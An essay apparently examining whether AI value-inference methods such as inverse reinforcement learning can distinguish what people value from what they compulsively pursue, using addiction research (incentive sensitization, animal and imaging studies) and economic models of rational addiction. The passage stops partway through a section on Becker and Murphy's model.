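# Wanting and liking in addiction as a test for AI that infers human values

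## Wanting, liking and valuing, and how an AI infers them

Preference inference means working out what a person wants or values from evidence, usually a record of their choices. Economists have done it for most of a century. Engineers now build it into software that suggests films, plans routes and acts on people's behalf, because nobody can write down in advance everything a user cares about. The standard methods assume that people mostly choose what is better for them and make only random mistakes. Addiction is a hard case for that assumption because someone with an addiction may pursue a drug for years, enjoy it no more than at the start, and say throughout that they want to stop. An AI that learned only from that pursuit could infer that the drug is among the things the person values most.

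In a hypothetical case, a woman has bought alcohol on 24 of the last 30 evenings. When someone asks her to rate a drink while she is having it, she calls it pleasant. She says she wants to stop, and she once asked a friend to hold her money.

An observer who had only the receipts would conclude that she values drinking a good deal, since she had thirty chances to keep her money and took six. Her ratings fit that conclusion, though they leave open whether the pleasure is why she buys, and whether she thinks it worth the money and the mornings after. A listener who had only heard her talk would conclude the opposite. But talk costs her nothing, and she may say she wants to stop because her sister is in the room. The business with the friend is harder to dismiss, because it did cost her something: while the friend had the money, she couldn't buy groceries with it either. Economists call this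 a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices. The natural reading is that on that day she expected to buy drink and preferred not to. Then again, she did it once, and on plenty of evenings since she could have done it again and didn't. Perhaps the request showed what she really thinks, or perhaps she was having a bad week. (The friend may also just have been a safer place for cash than her kitchen drawer.)

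### Three things to tell apart

The word "want" covers at least two things. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) puts one of them in quotation marks. "Wanting" is incentive salience, the motivational pull of a reward when a person meets a cue for it. A cue is a sight, place or thought that has come to predict the reward. For a drinker, it might be the corner shop or six o'clock. The pull can act on someone who has no conscious wish for the reward. Wanting without quotation marks has its ordinary meaning, a wish with a goal that the person could state. The two usually go together, but they separate when a recovering addict sincerely wants to abstain, meets a cue, "wants" the drug and relapses.

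Liking is the pleasure a person gets from consuming a reward. Berridge and Robinson explain addiction by incentive sensitization, a lasting increase in the brain's "wanting" response to a drug and its cues after repeated use. Liking need not increase with it. Because cues trigger "wanting", it comes in bursts, which Berridge and Robinson say last seconds or minutes. Stress, excitement or a first drink can make these bursts stronger. A drinker may therefore feel almost no urge to drink at noon and be on her way to buy alcohol at six, so what an observer infers about her will depend on when it observes her.

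Craving is the conscious feeling of strongly desiring a drug or activity. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) think that "wanting" can be felt as craving but can also occur without it. Craving often accompanies relapse, yet people sometimes work for a drug without feeling any. Cocaine users, for example, kept pressing a button for a dose they called worthless without feeling any craving, so a person who truthfully reports no craving may still "want" the drug.

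Valuing is judging on reflection that something is worth having or doing. The philosopher Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, gave the example of a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and feels a desire to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no good at all in doing this, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. Watson thought such cases were rare. More often, people see some good in a thing but desire it far more than that good warrants. A drinker may well be like this, since a glass of wine has some good in it. Addiction may also produce cases like the squash player's. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, hold that addicts can relapse while seeing their drug as nasty, damaging and worthless in every respect.

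An AI that infers human values needs to distinguish valuing from liking as well as from "wanting", because people can enjoy what they don't value and value what they don't enjoy. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, ties valuing more closely to liking, suggesting as a preliminary conjecture that the values that matter to us are those with a liking component. But a drinker may enjoy every glass and still judge that the drinking is not worth what it does to her. Her pleasure is only one of the things she weighs, so an AI that measured it perfectly would learn what she likes but not what she values. Watson doubted even that pleasure is obviously good in itself, apart from the worth of the thing enjoyed. People also value sitting up with a sick parent, though few of them enjoy it.

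The same receipts could come from any of these people:

| Who is buying | "Wanting" | Liking | Valuing the drink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone content with her evening wine | some | yes | yes |
| Someone who enjoys it and judges it not worth the cost | strong | yes | no |
| Someone who has stopped enjoying it and wishes to be rid of it | strong | little | no |
| A wine critic who has tired of wine | weak | little | yes, for her work |

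A strong appetite for something is compatible with valuing it, and the table does not imply otherwise. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would think it a loss to swap dinner for nourishing capsules. Someone can likewise value an evening drink because it satisfies a taste for drink. But an unmet urge is also unpleasant, which gives a person a reason to get rid of it, and having the drink is one way to do that. If this is why the drinker buys, she values the relief from the urge, and anything else that brought that relief would do as well.

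Watson takes a person's values to be the ends and principles they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making for a good life. He also saw that these are hard to identify, because a desire can colour judgement for as long as it lasts. At six o'clock the drinker sincerely says a drink is exactly what the evening calls for, and at breakfast she regrets having thought so. Watching what she does doesn't settle the question either, because valuing a thing and merely desiring it both partly consist in being disposed to try to get it. Her behaviour is still some evidence, however. If her professed wish to stop had never moved her to do anything, that would be a reason to doubt that she held it, which is why the episode with the friend matters.

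### From choices to a reward function

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from someone's choices. In the textbook version, given in *Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont, 2018), a rational consumer must prefer the bundle of goods she chose to any bundle that costs less. So if the drinker buys wine instead of a cheaper bottle of juice, she prefers the wine. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice and dropping mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far, and most now seem to treat preferences as psychological. Holton and Berridge make the fair point that defenders of the older view never confused wanting with liking. They kept wanting, which they could observe, and rejected liking as illusory or beyond the reach of science.

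Inferring values from choices alone combines everything that moves a person into one measure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads among the things that revealed preferences mix in with values. Sotala gives the example of a test in which young children get the treats from whichever tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so receive two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who took the pointing as a choice between outcomes would have to conclude that these children prefer fewer treats.

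Computer scientists have their own version of the method, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, expect this problem to become more pressing as personalised AI assistants have to infer what their users want. IRL already works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They also show that econometricians independently arrived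 at much the same mathematics. The assumption that people roughly choose what suits them seems harmless enough for driving, where few people choose a route out of compulsion.

No method can get from behaviour to rewards without a behavioural model, an assumption that links a person's reward function to what they do, including their errors. The common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an option rise exponentially with its reward. With two options, buying and not buying, it reads:

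P(buy) = e^(β·r(buy)) / [e^(β·r(buy)) + e^(β·r(not))]

Here r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she almost never errs. Rearranging gives the quantity the observer is after:

r(buy) − r(not) = (1/β) · ln[P(buy) / P(not)]

With β set to 1, which just fixes the units, the drinker's 24 evenings of buying and 6 of abstaining give a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. This is positive, so the model rates buying as better for her. If her drinking gets worse and she buys on 29 evenings out of 30, the difference rises to ln 29, or about 3.37. The estimate would more than double even if her enjoyment had halved, because the formula uses only how often she buys. The model also treats the six evenings she abstained as mistakes, because it takes the option she chooses more often to be the better one.

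If a model assumes that human errors are random, it must attribute any steady lean toward the worse option to the reward, so it infers that people highly value what they compulsively pursue. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object that human errors are often systematic. Their example is a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model may predict this smoker's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

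Evans and colleagues' remedy is to change the behavioural model. In one of their simulations, an agent eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The standard model infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model allows for an agent who gives extra weight to immediate rewards and so is tempted when walking past the donut shop. It put the probability that the agent prefers the café at 0.59, only slightly better than even. The probability rose when they assumed in advance that large random errors were less likely. The result therefore depended heavily on their assumptions about how people err, as the standard model's results also do.

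The drinker example shows the same thing. Suppose a cue adds a pull, w, to the option of buying without making the drink better for her. Her receipts then determine only the sum of w and the difference in reward between buying and not buying, which is 1.39. She is better off buying if w is 0, but better off not buying if w is 2, because the reward difference is then −0.61. Both values of w predict 24 purchases in 30 evenings, so more receipts of the same kind would not show which is correct.

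### What passing the test requires

The test is whether an observer, using only data it could actually get, can tell a person who values the drug from a person who takes it under compulsion. An observer fails if it assumes that every heavy drinker loves drink, or that every heavy drinker is ill. Assuming that all drug users act under compulsion would misjudge many people. Robinson and Berridge report that only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and that many who misuse drugs when young stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

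An AI needs more than good prediction to pass the test, because two accounts of the drinker can predict her purchases equally well and still disagree about what is good for her. Setting aside choices made under addiction, as some welfare economists do, isn't enough either. Edelman and colleagues object that someone must first decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and the idea of preference provides no criterion for deciding. In the drinker's case, the unresolved question is whether addiction disqualifies her choices.

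One might also doubt that there is always an answer. The blogger Yvain, in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, imagines hating every second at the slot machines but staying so as not to miss the jackpot. This could describe a gambling addict or a person who enjoys jackpots and will do what it takes to win one, and Yvain thinks talk of "preferences" is not very useful here. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, and that momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and abstract values can conflict within one person. These worries seem right about some people, but they don't show that the contented drinker and the desperate one are alike. A sensible method could report "undecided", or a matter of degree, where that is accurate.

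The observer has three kinds of data: behaviour, including precautions as well as purchases; people's reports of their pleasure, their cravings and what they think is worthwhile; and bodily measures, such as brain scans and facial reactions.

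## Brain experiments and bodily measures of wanting and liking

Brain scans and facial reactions are appealing as evidence because people have little control over them. A drinker can misreport how much she enjoys a drink, and her receipts don't show why she bought it. Neuroscientists have good evidence that "wanting" and liking have separate causes in the brain, so an observer might be able to measure each of them. However, most of that evidence comes from animals whose brains the researchers had altered, and the instruments available for a living person are much cruder.

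### The theory in three steps

Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive-sensitization theory in 1993 partly to fill gaps in the usual explanation of addiction. For much of the twentieth century, that explanation was that people first take a drug for pleasure and later keep taking it to escape withdrawal. But nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is over.

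Repeated use of an addictive drug can sensitize the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of nerve cells that release dopamine into the nucleus accumbens and other regions deep in the brain. Sensitization means that the same dose comes to have a larger effect, the opposite of tolerance. In the 1980s researchers noticed that rats became more and more active after repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine, and traced this to a larger release of dopamine. Doses spaced apart had the strongest effect, and some animals were far more susceptible than others, depending on their genes, sex and past stress.

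The second step is that sensitization lasts. It persists for months or years after the last dose, in rats and in people.

The third step is that dopamine produces "wanting", especially in response to cues, but does not produce pleasure. Together, these steps imply that a susceptible person who keeps taking a drug will "want" it more and more when she encounters its cues, and that this "wanting" will persist long after she stops taking it, regardless of how her enjoyment changes.

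The argument depends mostly on that third step. In the 1980s nearly everyone, including Robinson and Berridge, believed that dopamine caused pleasure. If it did, sensitization would make people enjoy their drug more, and they could take less of it for the same enjoyment, but nobody thinks addiction works that way.

### Changing one without the other

Rats cannot say how much they enjoy sugar, so researchers watch their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as do human babies, monkeys and apes. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, use these expressions as a measure of liking. They note that the expressions change with hunger and learned aversions, which suggests that they reflect more than the amount of sugar on the tongue.

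Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested whether liking needs dopamine by injecting rats with a toxin that kills dopamine cells. In some rats, the toxin removed 98 or 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring striatum. Rats with this much dopamine loss can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them. Yet the rats made normal liking expressions when the researchers put a sugar solution into their mouths, and normal disgusted expressions in response to bitter quinine.

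Two further experiments make it less likely that these faces are only reflexes that survive the loss of the part of the brain that matters. The depleted rats learned a new dislike, gaping at a sweet taste after the researchers had trained them against it. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats by a route other than dopamine, also increased their liking expressions as it normally does. Their liking could therefore still go down and up. An observer who watched these rats' actions but not their faces would have concluded that sugar was worth nothing to them, which is the reverse of the mistake an observer might make about a drinker.

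Other experiments raise one process without changing the other. Berridge and colleagues describe a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens where a tiny injection of an opioid-like drug doubles or triples the liking expressions that sugar produces. Almost anywhere else in the accumbens, the same injection makes the rat eat more without increasing liking. Injecting amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, into the accumbens makes rats work harder for sugar, but only during the half-minute when a sugar cue is present, and again liking does not rise. The regions that can produce "wanting" are also larger and easier to activate than those that can produce liking, which Berridge and colleagues suggest may be why "wanting" so often exceeds liking.

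The most extreme separation of wanting from liking involves pain. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala respond to light. A laser lit these neurons through an optic fibre whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to light, touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could, often kicking bedding at it. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock just as the controls did, but they went back to the rod and climbed over a barrier when the researchers put one in the way.

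The same stimulation could also make a rat fixate on something pleasant. Warlow and colleagues let other rats choose between sugar and intravenous cocaine, and paired the laser with only one of the two rewards. By the fourth day, the rats chose whichever reward came with the laser 87 per cent of the time, while controls split their choices about evenly.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the shock-rod experiment and showed that laser stimulation of only the amygdala neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor was enough to reproduce the effect. Controls took an average of 3.2 shocks on the first day and 0.6 on the third, while the D1 rats averaged 14.8 and 14.6. On the fourth day the researchers left the laser off, and the D1 rats' average fell to 2.1. When the laser came back on the fifth day, it rose to 11.5.

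The stimulation does not seem to have drawn rats to the rod by dulling the pain. They still flinched, and they began avoiding the rod almost as soon as the laser was off, which suggests that they had known all along that it hurt. They also don't seem to have put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser. Some rats would work for the laser alone, but about a fifth of the D1 rats never did, and rats like these were still strongly drawn to the rod. Any rat could have had the laser without a shock by hovering close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. When a dummy rod turned on the laser but gave no shock, stimulated rats touched it no more often than controls did.

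Nguyen and Berridge think it is more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod than that they "wanted" the shocks. An observer who inferred from the climbing that the rats valued being shocked would therefore be wrong both about what attracted them and about whether it was good for them. The attraction mostly disappeared without the laser, whereas sensitization lasts for years. The experiment shows that an animal can pursue something that gives it no pleasure. It doesn't show that drugs commonly cause this in people, and Robinson and Berridge suggest only that it may happen in a few extreme cases.

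### A formula for the pull of a cue

"Wanting" is hard to infer partly because it can change without any new experience of the reward. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe an experiment from their laboratory with rats that had never been short of salt. The rats learned that one tone meant a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth and another meant a squirt of salt water three times as salty as the sea, which rats find disgusting. The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the accumbens. The neurons fired strongly only to the sugar tone. Overnight, the researchers used drugs to drain the rats of sodium. The next day they played the tones without either solution, and the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone.

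A later version, known as the Dead Sea salt experiment, used a metal lever as the cue for salt. Rats that had learned to avoid the lever jumped on it and gnawed it the first time they saw it while deprived of salt.

Zhang and colleagues account for such changes by adding a term for bodily state, κ, to a standard formula for learned value. In the version that multiplies, the pull of a cue is

pull = κ·r + γ·V(next)

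In this formula, r is the immediate reward that the cue predicts, V(next) is the learned value of what follows, and γ is a discount for delay, between 0 and 1. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary learned value. Appetite or sensitization raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this version on drug sensitization, using two cues in a row before sugar. The first cue is the earliest sign that sugar is coming, and the second comes just before it arrives. Suppose that the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. No reward immediately follows the first cue, so its pull is κ × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whatever κ is. The second cue's pull is κ × 1. Normally κ is 1, so the two pulls are nearly equal, at 0.9 and 1. If sensitization raises κ to 3, they become 0.9 and 3. The model therefore predicts that sensitization will immediately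 strengthen the response to the second cue in particular. An account based on learning alone predicts no change until the rats have tasted sugar again in their sensitized state. The researchers gave rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, waited a month and recorded again. They found the extra firing mainly at the second cue, as their model predicted.

Multiplication can't explain the salt result, because multiplying a negative number by a larger κ makes it more negative. If the salt tone has a value of −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the product is −6.5, and the rat should avoid the tone even more. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second formula for such cases, which adds the logarithm of κ. This gives −1.3 + ln 5, or about 0.3, which makes the tone mildly attractive. Choosing between the two formulas based on the result is a weakness, but they give a sensible reason for using the additive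 one, because it keeps the best of several salty drinks the best when all of them change from unpleasant to pleasant.

The additive version has the same form as the drinker's receipts problem in the previous section, with ln κ replacing w. There, w was the pull that a cue adds to buying, and receipts alone were not enough to separate it from the reward. A bodily measure could in principle provide κ without relying on choice data.

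The salt result is of limited help because it separates "wanting" from what a rat has learned to expect but not from liking, since a rat short of salt also comes to like the taste. The role of dopamine is unclear too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons responded strongly to the taste of salt in sodium-depleted rats, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the rats' appetite for it. And some changes of bodily state have no effect until the animal has learned from them. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts the salt rats with thirsty rats that could work for either sugar-water or food pellets. The thirsty rats favoured the sugar-water only if they had drunk it while thirsty before. So an observer who knew the exact state of someone's body would still not know how that state had changed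 the "wanting" triggered by a given cue.

The strength of a cue's attraction also does not always match how much reward it predicts. Robinson and Berridge report that rats are more attracted to a cue that food follows half the time than to one that food always follows. Berridge and colleagues describe individual differences among rats that have all learned that a lever signals food. Some rush to the food tray, while others rush to the lever and try to eat it.

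### Dopamine in people

Destroying volunteers' dopamine cells would be unethical, but Parkinson's disease causes a similar loss. According to Robinson and Berridge, patients rate sweet tastes and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about pursuing them. In healthy volunteers, treatments that temporarily suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, including drugs, but do not change their ratings of liking. These results agree with those from the dopamine-depleted rats, though the effects on dopamine are much weaker in people and the evidence consists of their ratings.

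Parkinson's patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or gamble compulsively. But up to 45 per cent of patients who take dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, may develop strong new urges, sometimes amounting to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Some patients instead crave L-dopa, the medicine from which the brain makes dopamine, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions, though they don't like their medicine more than other patients do. In one imaging study, L-dopa released more dopamine in patients with these problems than in other patients while both groups looked at pictures related to addiction. In another, the amount of dopamine released correlated with how much patients said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

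This is about as close as anyone comes, outside the laboratory, to seeing "wanting" switched on in a person. It also shows how much an observer can learn from knowing when a pursuit began. A patient's casino losses look like anyone else's until the observer learns that the gambling started a few months after a new prescription, but most people with addictions have no such date in their records.

Medicines that reduce drinking could provide a further test. Researchers are trying semaglutide and related drugs in people with alcohol use disorder. These drugs imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 and were first used for diabetes and obesity. A fall in drinking or craving would not by itself show that a drug acts on "wanting", because someone who enjoys alcohol less should in time crave it less too. To distinguish an effect on wanting from an effect on enjoyment, a trial would need to have participants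 rate their enjoyment of a drink while having it, separately from their craving beforehand.

### What an observer could measure in one person

Facial expression is the measure closest to liking. It was designed to measure how an animal or a baby reacts in the first few seconds of a taste, and it works best for that. Adults can fake their expressions, for example by smiling politely at bad wine. The measure is weakest for the pleasures that matter most in addiction, because much of the pleasure of alcohol comes after the taste, and an injected drug has no taste to react to.

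Some scientists doubt that such expressions show pleasure at all. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, discusses the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's view that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that people's reports are the only reliable way to detect one. On this view, a rat that licks its lips is reacting, but nobody can establish that it feels anything. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either. He also cites an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their mood didn't change, but after the happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered to pay more for it, and after the angry faces they did the reverse. Berridge seems right that people can have emotional reactions they don't feel. But this makes facial measures harder to use for inferring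 values, because it isn't obvious that a pleasure someone never feels should count as a benefit to her.

The easiest way to measure "wanting" is through attention. People addicted to a drug look at pictures of it even when they are trying to look elsewhere. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which heroin users whose attention was drawn more strongly were more likely to relapse in the next three months, and another in which lowering people's dopamine made alcohol cues hold their attention less. These studies are good evidence about groups, but the measure may still be of little use for judging one person. Suppose 60 per cent of those who relapse score above some cut-off, as do 40 per cent of those who don't. If half of all users relapse, a high score raises one user's estimated chance of relapse only from 50 to 60 per cent. These figures are invented, but many psychological measures that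 differ reliably between groups overlap at least this much between individuals. Stress also raises the score, and someone may stare at a bottle because she sells wine or is frightened of it.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) reviews many studies in which pictures of opioids activated the nucleus accumbens and related regions in people who used the drugs. In one study, people whose craving changed more also showed larger changes in the accumbens. But the pictures also activated regions involved in memory, bodily sensation and planning. Accumbens activity also doesn't measure "wanting" alone, since in rats the region contains sites for both "wanting" and liking within a few millimetres of each other.

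Positron emission tomography (PET) measures dopamine release more directly. The researcher injects a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released by the brain occupies some of those receptors, so less of the tracer attaches. However, the tracer responds weakly. Robinson and Berridge cite a calibration with amphetamine in which dopamine rose by about 44 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in tracer binding. At that rate, a doubling of dopamine release would reduce binding by only about 2.3 per cent. A change that small would be easy to miss in one person, so a scan that shows no change is weak evidence that dopamine release stayed the same.

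All of these measures also depend on where the person is. In a laboratory, people who use cocaine may show a reduced dopamine response to a stimulant drug, but researchers have found sensitized responses when they let users prepare cocaine with their own equipment in their usual way. Robinson and Berridge suggest that being in a place where someone has never taken the drug suppresses the response. Similarly, flight attendants who smoke report little craving for most of a long flight and much more shortly before landing.

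An experiment with rats suggests that setting may change which individuals look most compulsive. Bauer and Richard (2026), in *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion-Resistant Alcohol Drinking*, added bitter quinine to the alcohol of ten rats. The rats tolerated the bitterness better when a sound announced each chance to drink than when they had a bottle in their home cage. A rat's tolerance in one setting did not predict its tolerance in the other. The sample was small, and the two settings differed in more than the sound. If people are similar, a brain scan in a hospital may be a poor guide to how a drinker responds outside the corner shop.

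### Too much dopamine, or too little

The psychiatrist Nora Volkow and others have argued that addiction involves too weak a dopamine response. They say repeated drug use dulls the reward system, so the person no longer gets the pleasure she used to from the drug or from anything else. Their main evidence is that PET scans often show fewer D2 dopamine receptors in people with addictions.

Robinson and Berridge reply that neurons may lose receptors because heavy drug use has flooded them with dopamine, which would make the shortage a result of addiction rather than its cause. Some studies find no shortage. Others find one in people whose brains also respond unusually strongly to drug cues, which suggests that both sides could be describing the same people at different moments. Tolerance can also hide sensitization for days or weeks after heavy use stops. In rats that had taken cocaine for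 six or more hours a day, researchers found the sensitized response when they retested after 30 days without the drug.

These replies are reasonable, but they come from the researchers who proposed the theory, and they make the theory hard to refute. A defender can blame a negative result on the setting, on recent drug use or on an insensitive scanner. Researchers could test the theory more fairly by scanning the same people several weeks after they last used, once with their usual equipment and once without, and by stating beforehand what result would count against it. The dispute also matters for detecting addiction from a scan, because the warning sign would be a weak response if Volkow is right and a strong response to a cue if Robinson and Berridge are right.

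### Withdrawal and habit

An older rival to the theory holds that people keep taking a drug mainly to escape feeling bad. In its modern form, developed largely by the neuroscientist George Koob, repeated use strengthens the brain's stress systems, including a chemical called CRF, until the person needs the drug to feel normal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for this reason, but doubt that it explains relapse long after withdrawal has ended. They cite a study in which people who had given up heavy cocaine use showed only modest, short-lived symptoms and no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. CRF may also not be a reliable sign of distress. Rats given extra CRF in the accumbens or amygdala pursue rewards harder, and some seek out the stimulation. People have also reportedly relapsed after good news, such as a promotion.

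Each account is probably true of some people, and which one applies affects what can be inferred from a purchase. Someone who drinks to stop her hands shaking benefits from the drink, even if she would much rather not need it, while someone who drinks because a shop sign set off an urge may not benefit at all.

A third possibility is that addictive acts are automatic habits. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. He had lit up automatically on finishing the apple. If addiction were like this, buying a drug would reveal neither a value nor much "wanting". Habit theorists often test for habit by making a reward worthless and seeing whether an animal keeps working for it. Robinson and Berridge object that the animal might keep working for other reasons, including strong "wanting".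 They also point out that people with addictions improvise to find money, track down new dealers and negotiate under difficult conditions, none of which is automatic. Some habit theorists answer that addictive habits have a special "must do" quality, but if that quality is a strong motive, their theory is close to incentive sensitization. The neuroscientist Trevor Robbins resists treating it as a motive and suggests that addictive acts may be more like the tics of Tourette's syndrome, without a motive behind them.

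An observer without a brain scanner could still get some evidence of whether a person buys a drink out of habit or because she "wants" it. If the usual shop is closed, a person acting purely out of habit should falter, whereas one who "wants" a drink will look for another shop. The search would not show whether she also likes the drink or thinks it worth having.

### Opioids

Much of the early evidence for incentive sensitization came from studies of cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on dopamine. David Nutt and other critics think the theory fits those drugs but fits opioids such as heroin poorly. They cite a PET study in which a 50-milligram injection of heroin gave addicted people a euphoric high without any measurable release of dopamine. A second study from the same group also found no measurable release, even when people were expecting heroin. Aldo Badiani and colleagues suggest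 that the two kinds of drug work differently, because both people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places.

Robinson and Berridge have always denied that dopamine causes euphoria, so euphoria without dopamine is not in itself a problem for them. The missing response to expected heroin is harder for them to explain. They point out that the people scanned in both negative studies had used heroin for about a decade and had taken methadone, another opioid, 24 hours earlier, when tolerance should hide sensitization. Two studies of people not dependent on opioids did find dopamine release after other opioids. In one, morphine reduced tracer binding by 8 or 9 per cent. Critics call that very small, but by the amphetamine calibration it would mean that dopamine had risen to between four and five times its normal level. Robinson and Berridge accept Badiani's finding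 but say that where people like to take a drug is a different question from why some of them can't stop.

Researchers concede that the evidence that opioids release dopamine in people is scant and somewhat contradictory, and no study has yet shown that heroin itself does. Brain responses to opioid cues, and the craving those cues trigger, are better established. The theory probably covers some opioid addiction, but an observer should not assume that a measure of "wanting" tested on cocaine users will work for heroin users.

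### Liking as a forecast

Even with a perfect measure of liking, we still wouldn't know what liking itself measures. In a 2022 paper in PLOS Biology, the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed that liking is an early estimate of a thing's long-run worth. An animal that eats a berry won't find out for hours whether the berry nourished it, and by then it will have done so many other things that it would struggle to learn which of them helped. A sweet taste gives the animal a provisional estimate of the berry's worth right away.

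The estimate can be wrong, so the brain must be able to correct it. Suppose a sweet taste earns a credit of 5. If the food turns out to contain nothing useful, as with an artificial sweetener, a later correction of −5 brings the total to zero. The early credit speeds up learning, but it need not change which foods the animal ends up treating as best, because the correction cancels it.

If Dayan is right, an AI that added up a person's moments of liking would be counting forecasts of benefits as if they were the benefits themselves. The pleasure of a drug might be a forecast of some benefit that never comes. Dayan's view weakens the idea that liking is the true reward and "wanting" merely a distortion of it. It is compatible with the experiments on rats' faces, which show what changes liking but not what liking is for.

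### No signal for valuing

Long-run worth in Dayan's sense is still not the same as valuing. Suppose an observer had every measurement this research could one day provide: the strength of a drinker's "wanting" outside the shop, her liking at each sip and her dopamine release throughout. A contented drinker and one desperate to stop could produce the same readings. They differ in what they think of their drinking, and no one has found a bodily signal for that.

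Researchers probably couldn't identify a pattern of brain activity that marks valuing without relying on other kinds of evidence. They would first need people whose values they already knew, and they would have to learn those values by asking the people or watching what they chose.

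## Economic models of addiction: consistent plan, temptation or mistake

Economists who study addiction mostly work from what people buy, and they disagree about what an addict's purchases show. Some treat them as steps in a sensible plan, some as the result of a struggle with temptation, and some as mistakes. Each view has its own behavioural model, and the models can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a drinker would be better off if she couldn't get the drink.

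### A consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational. By "rational" they meant only that a person has stable preferences, foresees what her choices will lead to and follows a consistent plan. She may still care very little about the future. They also used "addiction" broadly, to include addictions to jogging and religion.

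In their model, a person's well-being at any moment depends on how much of the drug she is using (c), how much she consumes of everything else (y) and a stock of past use (S):

u = u(y, c, S)

Using the drug adds to the stock, and the stock fades at a rate d:

dS/dt = c − d·S

She chooses how much to use over her whole life so as to make this total as large as her money allows:

∫ e^(−σt) · u(y, c, S) dt

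Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future. If σ is 0.1 a year, a benefit ten years away counts about 37 per cent as much as it would today.

If the drug is harmful, a bigger stock makes her worse off, for instance through illness or lost earnings. But it also makes the next dose worth more to her. She foresees both effects, so the price she responds to includes the later harm as well as the money. As her past use builds up, the appeal of another dose rises and so does this full price. She uses more only if the appeal rises faster, which happens when

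(σ + 2d)·K > H

K measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of another dose, and H measures how quickly the harm mounts as the stock grows. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person is potentially addicted if this inequality holds, because using more now will then lead her to use more later. Suppose K is 1, H is 1.2 and d is 0.5. If her σ is 0.05, the left side is 1.05 and she is not potentially addicted. If her σ is 0.3, the left side is 1.3 and she is. Impatience therefore makes addiction to a harmful drug more likely, although even a very patient person could become addicted if K is large enough.

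The model accounts for some odd features of addiction. When K is large enough, there is a threshold stock below which use falls to zero and above which it rises. This would explain why people tend to smoke a fair amount or not at all, and why people who quit a strong addiction do so abruptly. The threshold also means that a temporary event can have a lasting effect. A soldier under extreme stress may use enough heroin to cross the threshold and stay addicted after the stress has gone. This happened to some American soldiers in Vietnam, although most stopped after they came home.

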